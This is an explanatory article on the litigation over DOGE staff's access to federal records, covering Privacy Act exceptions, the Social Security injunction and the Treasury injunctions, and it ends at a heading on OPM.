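# Court rulings on DOGE's access to Treasury, Social Security and OPM data

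## DOGE, the records it sought and the law on access

President Donald Trump launched the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, to modernize federal technology and cut spending. Within weeks, its staff had access to databases at the Treasury Department, the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Together, those databases cover nearly everyone in the United States and include bank details, medical histories and employment files. Unions, a retirees' organization and nineteen states began suing in February 2025. They argued mainly that the agencies broke federal law by giving DOGE access to the records, regardless of what DOGE then did with them.

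### What the executive order set up

Trump created DOGE by Executive Order 14158, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). Despite its name, DOGE is not a cabinet department, which only Congress can create. The order renamed the U.S. Digital Service as the U.S. DOGE Service and moved it into the Executive Office of the President, under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. The Obama administration had founded the Digital Service in 2014 to lend small groups of technologists to agencies with software problems. The order also set up a temporary organization within the renamed service, due to end on July 4, 2026, to carry out an 18-month "DOGE agenda".

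A separate clause required each agency head to establish an internal DOGE Team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. Some could be special government employees, who are temporary appointees. Agency heads chose the members in consultation with the DOGE Service's administrator, and team leads had to coordinate their work with the DOGE Service while advising their own agency head. A team member at SSA, for example, was therefore supposed to be an SSA employee working on an agenda that came from the White House. This dual position is central to much of the litigation because the Privacy Act treats an agency's own staff differently from outsiders.

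The order directed agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, software and IT systems "to the maximum extent consistent with law". A general clause added that the whole order must be carried out "consistent with applicable law". Trump also overrode earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access, insofar as a president can amend them directly. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the Privacy Act stayed in force. The order required the DOGE Service to follow "rigorous data protection standards", but its last clause ruled out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so anyone who wanted to hold DOGE to those standards had to sue under some other law.

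The July 2026 end date applied only to the temporary organization and left the rest of the order in place, including the clause on DOGE Teams. However, Trujillo (2026) wrote in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that many DOGE staff had left the government since the OPM suit began and that OPM had rescinded their database access. He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group on the plaintiffs' side of that case.

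### What the three agencies hold

Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes most of the federal government's payments, including benefits, tax refunds and salaries. To make them, it needs to know who the payees are and where they bank. The court orders summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump* refer to personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that can be tied to a named person, and payees' confidential financial information in the bureau's systems. Before January 20, 2025, the users of these systems included career bureau staff, approved maintenance contractors and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, which works with Treasury under a standing agreement.

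SSA has the broadest reach of the three agencies. It issues Social Security numbers and runs retirement, disability and survivor benefits for nearly 72 million people. The full Fourth Circuit's decision in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) lists citizenship status, birth dates, bank account numbers, tax information and medical history among the data SSA keeps. The disability program collects the most personal information. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025) mentioned prescriptions, mental-health treatment and test results for conditions such as HIV.

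OPM acts as the federal government's human resources department. It holds records on tens of millions of current and former employees, job applicants and family members. Judge Denise Cote, who has the OPM case in New York, described the systems one by one in her June 2025 opinion in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (FindLaw's text). The electronic personnel folder contains Social Security numbers, bank accounts, home addresses and details about relatives. A data warehouse collects payroll and training records from several dozen sources outside OPM. Other systems cover performance reviews, recruitment and health insurance. USAJOBS, the government's hiring site, keeps applicants' submissions even if they were never hired. The parties agreed that people working on the DOGE agenda received access to at least fourteen OPM systems, most of which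 contain personally identifiable information.

Some OPM records could expose people to harms beyond fraud. Cote pointed to security clearance data that might reveal undercover staff's intelligence connections, and to information that would help someone find an administrative law judge and retaliate. Nobody can opt out, and some systems keep data permanently. In 2015, attackers obtained background information from OPM's security clearance files on more than 21 million people.

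### The Privacy Act

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, when agencies were moving their files onto computers and the Watergate investigations had uncovered White House "enemies' lists" and wiretaps on officials and reporters. The Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1974) reproduces the text. The Act protects citizens and lawful permanent residents and applies to any "system of records", a group of records that an agency searches by name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number.

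Under the basic rule, an agency may not disclose a record from such a system to any person or to another agency unless the individual has asked for the disclosure or consented to it in writing. The Act does not define "disclose". The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' practice, interpreted the word in 1975 guidance to include granting access to a record as well as handing one over.

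There are now thirteen exceptions to the ban, and two of them matter most here:

- The need exception, 552a(b)(1), lets officers and employees of the agency that maintains a record see it if they "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". An agency that relies on it has to show that the recipient works for that agency, and also that the person's job requires the record. The Act leaves "need" undefined. Cote took her test from a federal appeals court decision of 2000, *Bigelow v. Department of Defense*: did the official examine the record in connection with assigned duties, and did the official have to do so to perform them properly?
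- The routine-use exception, 552a(b)(3), can reach outside the agency. It permits disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. The agency must describe each routine use in the Federal Register and give the public at least 30 days' notice of a new one, with a chance to comment.

The Act requires an agency to log the date, purpose and recipient of most disclosures, and to keep the log for at least five years. Disclosures under the need exception are exempt, so the Act does not require an agency to log who within the agency saw a file.

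Even when a disclosure is lawful, 552a(e)(10) also requires an agency to establish "appropriate administrative, technical and physical safeguards" for the security and confidentiality of its records, and to guard against anticipated threats that could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness to the people in them. Under 552a(e)(9), agencies must set rules of conduct for those who handle records and train them in those rules. An agency could in principle satisfy the need exception and still break the law by giving access to people it had not trained.

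The remedies are much narrower than the duties. A court may order an agency to correct someone's record or to release a record to the person it concerns. For other violations, including unlawful disclosure and poor security, an individual who has suffered an adverse effect can sue for money, but wins only if the agency's conduct was "intentional or willful". A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 for anyone entitled to recovery, plus costs and attorney fees. The listed civil remedies do not include a court order to stop an agency from disclosing records.

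### Why the plaintiffs use the Administrative Procedure Act

The DOGE plaintiffs mostly wanted such an order, because damages would come late and would not end anyone's access to the records. They therefore sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary, and argued that the agencies' action was unlawful because it violated the Privacy Act. In the OPM case, Cote dismissed the unions' two claims under the Privacy Act itself in April 2025 but let the alleged violations support their other claims. These included the APA claims and an "ultra vires" claim, an argument that officials acted wholly outside their legal authority.

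To sue under the APA, a plaintiff must generally challenge a "final agency action", roughly a completed decision with legal consequences, and must have no other adequate remedy in court. Both conditions can be hard to meet in a data case. Agencies often grant system access through a series of emails and account requests, without signing and publishing a formal decision. The government can also argue that Congress already chose damages as the remedy for privacy violations.

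Plaintiffs in at least one case have lost on the first condition. In March 2026 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, granted the government summary judgment, a final ruling without trial, against two unions and an advocacy group that wanted to keep DOGE out of Treasury's payment data. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs had standing but had not shown a final agency action.

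### Standing, injunctions and stays

Courts interpret Article III of the Constitution to require that a plaintiff have standing, meaning a real stake in the dispute. The plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent; that the defendant likely caused it; and that a court could likely remedy it. Showing that the defendant violated a statute is not enough by itself. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that an injury is concrete if it bears a close relationship to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized as grounds for a lawsuit. Unions and membership groups can establish standing through their members, as most of the DOGE plaintiffs seek to do.

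Lawsuits like these take years, so the early fights were over what should happen in the meantime. A temporary restraining order holds matters in place for a short time until a hearing. A preliminary injunction lasts longer, binding a party while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) a plaintiff who wants one must establish four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, to win the underlying legal argument.
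2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, meaning harm that money or a later order could not put right.
3. The balance of equities, which compares the hardship to each side, favors the plaintiff.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The federal courts in New York usually merge the last two when the government is the defendant, since the government's interest and the public's are supposed to be the same.

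A stay suspends a lower court's order, normally during an appeal. The party that lost in the lower court must request it, and in the DOGE cases that party was the government. *Nken v. Holder* (2009) gives four factors: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to succeed, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. These resemble the factors for a preliminary injunction, but the burden shifts to the government once the plaintiff has obtained the injunction and the government seeks to suspend it. In ruling on either request, a court assesses who is likely to win but does not decide the merits.

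### The government's position

The government has made broadly the same case from suit to suit. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a Department of Labor brief from a related suit over data at the Labor and Health departments, gives a full version. The government argues that DOGE Team members are employees of the agencies where they work, so giving them a record is an internal matter, and that they need the records because the President has told them to find waste, fraud and abuse. Trump added to those duties after the first order. In February 2025 he directed DOGE Teams to review contracts and grants, and in March Executive Order 14243 called for designated officials to have full and prompt access to unclassified data for the same anti-fraud purposes.

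The brief also argues that granting access was a routine workplace decision, not a final agency action. It contends that plaintiffs cannot use the APA to obtain sweeping orders that the Privacy Act does not provide for, and that no one suffers a constitutional injury merely because one government employee rather than another can open a file. These points rest on a broader claim that the President may decide how agencies modernize and that judges should not supervise the work. In its Supreme Court filings, the government accused the lower courts of "micromanaging".

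The government's argument about presidential direction addresses only part of the need exception. A president can assign someone the duty of looking for fraud, but the exception also requires that the duty call for the record in question. A search for improper payments might or might not require a named person's medical history. Whether a duty requires a particular record is a question of fact that depends on the people and systems involved, and the trial courts spent much of 2025 trying to answer it.

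### The four main cases

Two of the main cases began in Maryland, where federal appeals go to the Fourth Circuit, and two in New York, where they go to the Second Circuit. As far as public reports show, none is over. The SSA case returned to Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander after the Fourth Circuit's decision of April 2026. She had ordered discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, into allegations that DOGE flouted her earlier orders, and by mid-2026 she had declined to rescind that order, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. In the OPM case, the plaintiffs won summary judgment in October 2026 but still want any copies held by DOGE staff deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The latest detailed account of the states' Treasury case dates from November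 2025.

| Case | Trial court | Plaintiffs | Data | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AFSCME v. SSA* | District of Maryland | Two unions and the Alliance for Retired Americans | SSA records | Injunction suspended by the Supreme Court in June 2025 and vacated by the Fourth Circuit in April 2026; pending in the trial court |
| *New York v. Trump* | Southern District of New York | 19 states | Treasury payment systems | At last report (November 2025), a modified injunction in force and an appeal pending |
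| *AFGE v. OPM* | Southern District of New York | Two unions and individual current and former federal workers | OPM records | Summary judgment for the plaintiffs, October 20, 2026; remedy undecided |
| *AFT v. Bessent* | District of Maryland | American Federation of Teachers and others | Treasury, OPM and Education Department records | Injunction lost on appeal in August 2025; the full Fourth Circuit rejected parts of that appeal ruling in April 2026 |

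## Social Security: whether DOGE staff needed the records

In the SSA case, Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander ruled twice that the agency had probably broken the Privacy Act by opening its records to its DOGE Team. She issued a temporary restraining order on March 20, 2025, and replaced it with a preliminary injunction on April 17. Both rulings depended largely on the need exception, which lets an agency's own employees see a record if their duties require it. The government conceded that eight of the team's eleven members had access to personally identifiable information (PII), so the parties argued about why they had it.

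In her restraining-order ruling, which ran to 137 pages (Charalambous, 2025), Hollander wrote that the government had never offered "even a single reason" for unlimited access to all of SSA's record systems (NPR, 2025). She compared DOGE's approach to hitting a fly with a sledgehammer (Charalambous, 2025) and called its work a "fishing expedition" (Fortune, 2025). The government then gave more specific reasons, which she tested in the injunction opinion four weeks later.

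### How the team got its access

Much of the evidence came from Tiffany Flick, who retired in February 2025 as acting chief of staff after almost 30 years at SSA. According to Hollander's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Flick described heavy pressure to give Akash Bobba, a DOGE engineer, same-day access to SSA data. SSA swore him in by telephone at about 9 p.m. on February 10. Flick arranged for him to have an anonymized, read-only copy of the Numident, the master file of Social Security numbers, in a "sandbox" that kept him from accessing other data.

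The rushed copy had technical faults. Michael Russo, SSA's new chief information officer, demanded that Bobba have "everything, including source code" without waiting for a repair. Acting Commissioner Michelle King asked why the work required so much and, by Flick's account, got no answer. On February 16 the White House told King that President Trump had named Leland Dudek acting commissioner. Three days later Russo asked Dudek to let members of his office see copies of the Numident, the main benefit files and the payment files that SSA sends to Treasury, and Dudek replied, "Yes, please proceed."

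Flick was the plaintiffs' witness and left SSA just as the new leadership took over. But the government did not rebut her account, and SSA's own files from February and March contained only brief reasons for giving the team access.

### Whether the team members were SSA employees

SSA's DOGE Team consisted of five special government employees, whom SSA had appointed as experts, and six detailees (staff on loan from elsewhere in government). Two detailees came from the Labor Department and one each from NASA, OPM and the General Services Administration. The sixth apparently came from the DOGE Service.

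The government maintained that all eleven were SSA employees, as the need exception requires. Hollander assumed this without deciding it and turned to whether they needed the records. She found that some had received access before their paperwork was complete. SSA gave one Labor Department detailee access to PII on February 21, a day before the agreement for the detail was final. Another, Aram Moghaddassi, received access on March 11 but signed his memorandum of understanding on March 21. Flick stated that SSA does not consider a detailee an employee until the agreement is final. If she is right, the need exception could not have covered any records those two saw before their agreements were final.

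In his March 2026 ruling in *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor*, Judge John Bates did not resolve the factual dispute over the employment status of DOGE staff at other agencies. One person in that case had been detailed to the Department of Health and Human Services, the DOGE Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

As a fallback, the government argued that if members of the SSA team were not SSA employees, the routine-use exception applied, because SSA's published notices allow disclosure to student volunteers, personal-services contractors and other workers who technically lack federal employee status. Hollander answered that DOGE staff would still be federal employees or contractors even if they did not belong to SSA. The notices also cover only workers who need the PII, so the exception still depended on whether the team needed the records.

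### What the work required

Hollander took "need" in its ordinary sense of something required, and read it alongside an SSA regulation that allows disclosure within the agency only to an employee with a legitimate need to know. Earlier cases were of limited help because they mostly concerned the records of one person or a few people, such as the employment file that an agency's lawyer consulted to answer a discrimination complaint.

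The government said DOGE staff needed the records to carry out the modernization agenda in Executive Order 14158. Its lawyers argued that staff could not modernize a data system without access to it, or investigate improper payments without reading payment records. They also argued that the Privacy Act does not require each employee to justify access in writing. Such a requirement, they said, would let anyone who distrusted a new administration's staff challenge routine grants of access across the government.

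Hollander called the fight against fraud and waste laudable. Her objection was that SSA had not connected the team's tasks to the records it opened. Courts reviewing an agency's decision under the APA normally look at the reasons the agency had at the time, so she went through the access requests in SSA's files:

- On March 14 a team member asked for identifying information about beneficiaries and their application documents, because he was investigating "fraud, waste, and abuse and improper payments".
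- On March 15 Moghaddassi asked for immigration records, which he called "absolutely critical" for detecting fraud among people without citizenship.
- On March 17 a colleague asked for three members to see claims for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, "to understand how many people request SSI benefits". Hollander observed that this seemed to call only for a count.

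Dudek approved all three on the day he received them. Hollander found that he had never turned down a request or asked for a fuller explanation. She also noticed an apparent contradiction. Russo had assured Dudek in February that the team's access was read-only, but nine days later a team member proposed marking 100 people as dead in SSA's records as a test, and Dudek approved that too. As justification, the team suggested that anyone over 119 could reasonably be presumed dead.

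SSA identified specific projects only in late March, after the restraining order, when Dudek submitted a series of written declarations. He described three:

| Project | Aim | Dudek's reason for using identifiable records | Hollander's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are You Alive | Stop improper payments and fraud involving dead people's identities | Staff work on individual cases and may contact the people concerned | SSA can open identifiable records once a case looks suspicious |
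| Death Data Clean Up | Update the records of people SSA can conclude are dead | The work changes individual records | Dudek gave no rationale for providing non-anonymized records |
| Fraud Detection | Find fraud in direct-deposit changes, new claims and wage reports | Anonymization could hide useful details and prevent name matching | Dudek had himself described a method that starts with anonymized data |

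The government's argument is more persuasive for the death records than Hollander's short response suggests, because SSA cannot mark a specific person as dead in an anonymized file. But that justifies opening only the records of people who are probably dead, and the team had access to records on millions of others. Several of the March requests matched none of the three projects. For instance, Dudek had not described any project about immigrants obtaining Social Security numbers by fraud.

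### Why anonymized data would not do

According to Flick, people who review SSA's records for fraud normally start with high-level, anonymized data and open identifiable files only for the records that look suspicious. SSA had divided its anti-fraud work between two groups with different levels of access. Analysts looked for patterns, for example by listing the Social Security numbers attached to birth dates before 1920. Investigators examined individual cases, and might check when someone's bank routing number had changed. This division did not fully match Flick's general description, because a list of Social Security numbers is not anonymous. But each group saw only the data it needed for its part of the work, a principle known in SSA's security policy as "least privilege".

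The government replied that the team's access was not unusual for fraud work, because 30 to 40 employees in SSA's financial policy and program integrity office had the same access. Russo had told Dudek that the team members had completed SSA's standard training in ethics, privacy and information security, and the government's lawyers stressed that team members had the same confidentiality duties as other staff. The 30 to 40 employees' access does show that SSA considers broad access necessary for some jobs, but Flick answered that these employees, out of about 57,000, were highly trained specialists. Hollander saw no indication that SSA gave such access to other newcomers, and some team members received it while their background investigations were pending.

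Dudek's explanations also changed from one declaration to the next. On March 27 he wrote that anonymization was not feasible for the Fraud Detection project. On March 28 he wrote that the team member on that project would start with anonymized, aggregated data and would need individual records only when anomalies appeared, which is close to SSA's usual method. On April 1 he gave three reasons why anonymization would not work:

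1. Removing identities from such large data sets is difficult and takes a lot of staff time and computing resources.
2. The process would remove information that the team needed for its analysis.
3. The resulting data would almost certainly still contain some PII.

These are reasonable technical objections, but Dudek did not explain why the method he had described four days earlier would fail. Hollander invited him to clarify at the injunction hearing on April 15. Dudek did not attend, and the government chose to rely on its written submissions.

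At that hearing the government's lawyer conceded that SSA could anonymize the data, but said it would be burdensome. Russo had similarly written in his February memo that SSA had found no way to mask the data and still do the analysis at the necessary pace. Hollander replied that the Privacy Act has no exception for working faster when a viable alternative exists. She also doubted the urgency, because Dudek had told her that the Are You Alive project was work SSA had "never gotten around to".

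Hollander concluded that the government's explanations were "imprecise, contradictory, and insufficient", even with Dudek's declarations. At the hearing, the government had suggested that she consider only SSA's original files, but that would have excluded the declarations, which contained most of its explanation. At this preliminary stage, she found the plaintiffs likely to win on the Privacy Act and on their claim that SSA had acted arbitrarily.

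### The terms of the injunction

The injunction prohibited SSA from giving PII to anyone working on the DOGE agenda, subject to two allowances that largely followed the agency's own method of reviewing fraud:

- **Anonymized or redacted data.** Team members could see it once they had completed SSA's usual training, a background investigation comparable to that of regular staff who handle PII, and all required paperwork, including any detail agreement.
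- **Specific identifiable records.** Team members who met those conditions could see particular records if they also explained in writing why they needed each one and why an anonymized version would not do. Hollander specified that a general reference to searching for fraud or waste was not enough.

She also ordered DOGE staff to delete the non-anonymized PII they had obtained from SSA since January 20, to remove any software they had installed on the agency's systems, and not to access its computer code. The order did not restrict SSA employees who were not working on the DOGE agenda, and Hollander stated that it did not affect ordinary operations.

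The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on June 6, 2025, according to AFSCME's *Motion for Discovery* (2026). The full Fourth Circuit vacated it in April 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm.

### The corrections of January 2026

While that appeal was pending, the Justice Department filed a notice of corrections on January 16, 2026, telling Hollander that some of what she had heard in 2025 was wrong. The notice used information that SSA had given the department's lawyers the month before. The government later summarized the notice in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026).

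Some of the disclosures concerned events before the restraining order. On March 3, 2025, a team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security. He copied Steve Davis, then DOGE's operational leader, and a DOGE staff member formally assigned to the Labor Department, according to the blog emptywheel, which quotes the notice. SSA could not open the file but believed it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Team members also used links to share data through a server run by Cloudflare, an internet services company, and SSA could not determine what they had shared.

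According to the notice, the team had also been able to open more databases around the time of the order than the government had told the court, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) had granted two team members access after Hollander issued the order. SSA said that one of them never used the access and that there was no evidence the other had reached personally identifiable information (PII). That may not fully answer whether SSA complied, because the order restricted it from providing access to PII, whether or not anyone then looked at it.

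The government also disclosed that in March 2025 a political advocacy group had asked members of the team to analyze state voter rolls. Democracy Docket's *Court orders probe of DOGE's secret voter data deal after 'alarming' revelations* describes a "voter data agreement" between DOGE personnel and the group, which wanted to challenge election results. The government said SSA had seen no evidence that the group obtained SSA data.

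These disclosures bear on the need exception. Hollander had assumed that the records stayed within SSA, but the March 3 email may have carried PII to people outside the agency. Russo had declared in March 2025 that the team's overall goal was to detect fraud, waste and abuse in SSA's programs, and checking voter rolls for an outside group is hard to reconcile with that goal. It remains unclear what the team did with the data.

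In March 2026 the plaintiffs also sent Hollander a *Washington Post* report about a whistleblower who alleged that a former DOGE member claimed to have taken Social Security data to a new job. No court has tested the allegation.

### Discovery and the claim that the case is moot

In August 2025, Hollander put off the plaintiffs' request for discovery, saying she would not impose it on the government until she knew the case would survive the appeal. The plaintiffs asked again in February 2026 for discovery, including documents, written answers and depositions. In April, the Fourth Circuit found that the plaintiffs likely had standing, left them free to introduce further evidence, and called the government's corrections "alarming". Hollander restarted the case and granted the discovery request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order* (2026), filed on April 14. She gave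 the government a week to object.

It did so on April 21. The Social Security Administration argued first that the case was moot, meaning that the court had no live dispute left to resolve. It noted that every member of the DOGE Team had left the agency, that the temporary DOGE organization was due to expire on July 4, and that the plaintiffs had not asked for damages. But the plaintiffs had asked for the deletion of any data that DOGE obtained unlawfully, and the staff departures do not show whether copies survive elsewhere.

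The government's second argument was that the plaintiffs had challenged SSA's decision to grant access, not what the team later did with the data. It said they would have to amend their complaint before investigating misuse, and that the proper claim would probably be for damages under the Privacy Act. The government also objected that courts decide APA cases on the agency's record, normally without discovery. Hollander had acknowledged that rule in her 2025 opinion but listed exceptions, including cases where the record is incomplete or its integrity is in doubt. The government's corrections make it plausible that both exceptions apply here.

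In an *Order* of June 26, Hollander (2026) refused to rescind or suspend discovery. She called one of the government's arguments a "red herring", according to Law360. Public reports show no later ruling in the case. In November 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight sought some of the same information in a separate lawsuit, according to Bracken (2026), in *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*. It asked a federal court to make SSA release its communications with DOGE, including those about the handling of PII.

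## Treasury and OPM: vetting, training and security

In the two New York cases, the judges looked closely at both how and why the agencies had given DOGE staff access to their systems. Nineteen states sued over access to Treasury's payment systems on February 7, 2025. Two unions and three current or former federal workers sued OPM four days later.

### The overnight order on Treasury's systems

Judge Paul Engelmayer, the emergency duty judge, received the states' request in the evening and granted it on February 8, before the government had responded. His order limited access to civil servants at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service who needed it for their jobs and had passed the required checks and training. It barred all political appointees, special government employees and staff on loan from other agencies, and required Treasury to have them destroy anything they had downloaded since January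 20. He cited the risks that confidential information would leak and that the systems would become easier to hack.

The government objected the next day that the order's wording also covered Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior appointees, which it said raised constitutional concerns. It added that contractors and Federal Reserve staff needed access to keep the systems running. Judge Jeannette Vargas, who handled the case from then on, changed the order on February 11 to exempt Senate-confirmed officials, the existing maintenance contractors and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The DOGE Team had no Senate-confirmed members, so the order still barred it from access.

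The states had also alleged, mostly from press reports, that DOGE was feeding agency data into an open-source AI system on outside servers. The government produced evidence against this, and Vargas decided the next stage without relying on the allegation.

### How Treasury let the DOGE Team in

The *Opinion and Order* of February 21 (Vargas, 2025) granted the states a preliminary injunction. Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes almost 88% of the federal government's payments, worth about $5.46 trillion a year. The DOGE Team that wanted access to its systems had never had more than two members: Thomas Krause, who remained chief executive of a software company, and Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk's companies. Treasury had not appointed the attorney or human resources specialist that Trump's executive order called for.

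Treasury first hired Krause as a consultant, although regulations bar consultants from supervising staff or making final policy decisions. Three weeks later it reappointed him under a different authority, and he began overseeing the bureau. Elez started on January 21 and resigned on February 6.

The bureau drew up a four-to-six-week "engagement plan" that gave the team access to source code, applications and databases across the payment systems. Career staff recognized the danger and designed safeguards, but these worked only in part:

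| Safeguard | What Vargas found |
|---|---|
| Elez would be able to read live payment data but not change it | The bureau mistakenly gave him permission to change data in the system that agencies use to certify payments |
| His laptop had tools that could block USB drives and websites | Treasury did not say whether it had used them, and he could take screenshots |
| Treasury data would stay on the laptop | He emailed DOGE officials outside Treasury, which could not say whether the emails contained sensitive data |
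| The bureau would monitor his activity | Staff watched some sessions live, but were still reviewing his logs more than a week after he resigned |
| The bureau would give the team instructions on handling data | Neither man appeared to have had specific training in the federal rules on sensitive information |

None of this proves that Elez misused anything. He opened the certification system once, under the supervision of bureau staff, and a preliminary review of his logs found no activity outside the plan. Vargas was more concerned that Treasury needed a forensic review to find out what Elez had done.

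The government blamed the speed on the President's executive orders. Vargas pointed out that the DOGE order allowed agencies 30 days just to form their teams. She called the process "rushed and ad hoc" and found that it had increased the risk of exposing the states' information.

### Which claims Vargas accepted

The states could not rely on the Privacy Act because it protects individuals, not states. Under the zone-of-interests test, someone who sues under the APA over a violation of another law must have an interest that the other law arguably protects.

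The states replied that Treasury's systems also held their residents' personal data, some of which the states had uploaded to obtain Medicaid and other funding. But a state cannot sue the federal government on its residents' behalf, and the states had based their standing on their own bank details. Vargas thought it would be a "bait-and-switch" to let them establish standing with one injury and then invoke a law that addresses another.

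Claims under the laws on tax returns, Social Security numbers and the privacy of new government technology failed for the same reason. Vargas also found no evidence that Treasury had broken the conflict-of-interest law, and thought the constitutional claims were unlikely to succeed. She rejected the ultra vires claim, which requires a violation of a clear and specific prohibition. She wrote that the need exception did not clearly prohibit the team's access, which is not a finding that the team needed the records.

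Vargas accepted only the claim that Treasury had acted arbitrarily. An agency does so if, for example, it fails to consider an important aspect of a problem. She found that Treasury had probably done this by rushing to open critical systems despite knowing the risks.

Vargas based her finding of irreparable harm on the exposure of the states' bank details. In her view, Treasury had already disclosed them to the DOGE Team without authorization, and they might still reach hackers or DOGE officials elsewhere. The government called this speculative. No evidence showed that the details had reached anyone outside the government, but the bureau's own official had conceded that the access created security risks. Vargas also reasoned that she could find irreparable harm because the states had shown enough harm for standing.

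### Why DOGE could keep working on payment pauses

The DOGE Team had helped the bureau look for payments that might conflict with Trump's order on foreign aid. Bureau staff first searched by hand for incoming files from four federal accounts and copied them for the State Department to review. Elez then helped automate the search. On February 7 the bureau flagged four files and processed them the same day, after the State Department cleared them. On February 10 it flagged another, which the State Department asked it not to pay.

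The states wanted Vargas to forbid any process, automated or manual, that paused payments for reasons outside Treasury's authorized business. She refused because the ban would not address the injury they had sued over. Their lawyer had told her that interrupted funding was "not part of our case". The states argued that the ban would give Treasury less reason to bring in untrained engineers, but DOGE staff could still have accessed the same bank data to modernize the systems or look for fraud.

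Vargas did not rule that the pauses were lawful. In May 2025 the states challenged them directly in an *Amended complaint for declaratory and injunctive relief* (2025), alleging that Treasury's new automated process could block their money "based on ideology". In July the government asked Vargas to dismiss the complaint.

### How the injunction loosened

The February injunction barred everyone affiliated with DOGE from payment systems containing PII or payees' confidential financial information. Because Vargas had objected mainly to Treasury's procedures, she gave the department a chance to fix them. She ordered a report on the team's training, vetting, security measures, hiring and supervision, and then relaxed the injunction in stages:

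- **March 7.** Vargas's two-page order exempted an application that the Internal Revenue Service uses for purchasing. The government said it contained no personal or tax information belonging to the states. This change had nothing to do with training.
- **April 11.** Vargas let in Ryan Wunderly, a new team member, after the government filed 12 declarations showing that he had completed the same vetting and training as other Treasury employees with access. She declined to "micromanage" how Treasury supervised him. She also refused to reconsider her ruling on the Privacy Act.
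- **May 27.** She let in four more people, including Krause, and stopped requiring the court's approval for each newcomer.

The government had wanted her to end the injunction altogether. Vargas (2025), in her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of May 27, replied that the states did not have to rely on Treasury's assurances. But she saw little use in acting as the department's "de facto human resources officer" whenever someone joined the team. She therefore allowed access to any DOGE staff who met five conditions:

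1. They had completed the training described in Treasury's filings.
2. They had passed the same vetting as other Treasury employees with access.
3. They were subject to the bureau's security measures.
4. They were Treasury employees, hired in accordance with the law.
5. Treasury officials supervised them, and they reported directly to those officials.

By this point the injunction allowed DOGE staff access if they met five conditions. None of the conditions required a person to need a particular payee's bank details, whereas Hollander's injunction in the SSA case required a written reason before team members could see identifiable records. The injunctions differ because the legal claims did. Training could correct the careless process challenged in the Treasury case, but it could not establish the need for records at issue in the SSA case.

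### The Second Circuit appeal

The government appealed the original injunction and the April and May rulings. The *Notice of Appeal* (2025) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York is dated July 28, but two case trackers, Democracy Docket's *State of New York* and the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems*, give July 31. The office filed its opening brief, the *Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2025), in December.

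The states responded on March 23, 2026 with their *Brief for state appellees* (2026), in which they describe DOGE's disbanding and argue that the Second Circuit should dismiss the appeal as moot. If the court disagrees, they argue that they still have standing. In the SSA case, the government was the party that called the dispute moot, to stop discovery. The states have a different incentive, because a dismissal would spare them a ruling on whether Vargas was right. Public reports show no decision.

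### The retirees' case in Washington

Individuals, unlike states, can invoke the Privacy Act, but the plaintiffs in *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* still lost. The retirees' group and two unions challenged DOGE's access to the same Treasury systems. On March 7, 2025, two weeks after Vargas granted the states a preliminary injunction, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly denied these plaintiffs one because they had not shown irreparable harm. In March 2026, she issued a final ruling against them because there was no final agency action.

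Vargas had found that the engagement plan was a final agency action. Bessent had approved the plan and the bureau had carried it out, so she considered the decision complete even though Treasury had not published a rule. She also thought the plan had legal consequences, because it disclosed confidential information and created a risk of further disclosure. Vargas's conclusion was preliminary, while Kollar-Kotelly's decided the case before her.

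Another early attempt failed on the day Vargas issued her injunction, when a federal court in Virginia denied a request by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, for a temporary restraining order against OPM and Treasury.

### Who got access at OPM

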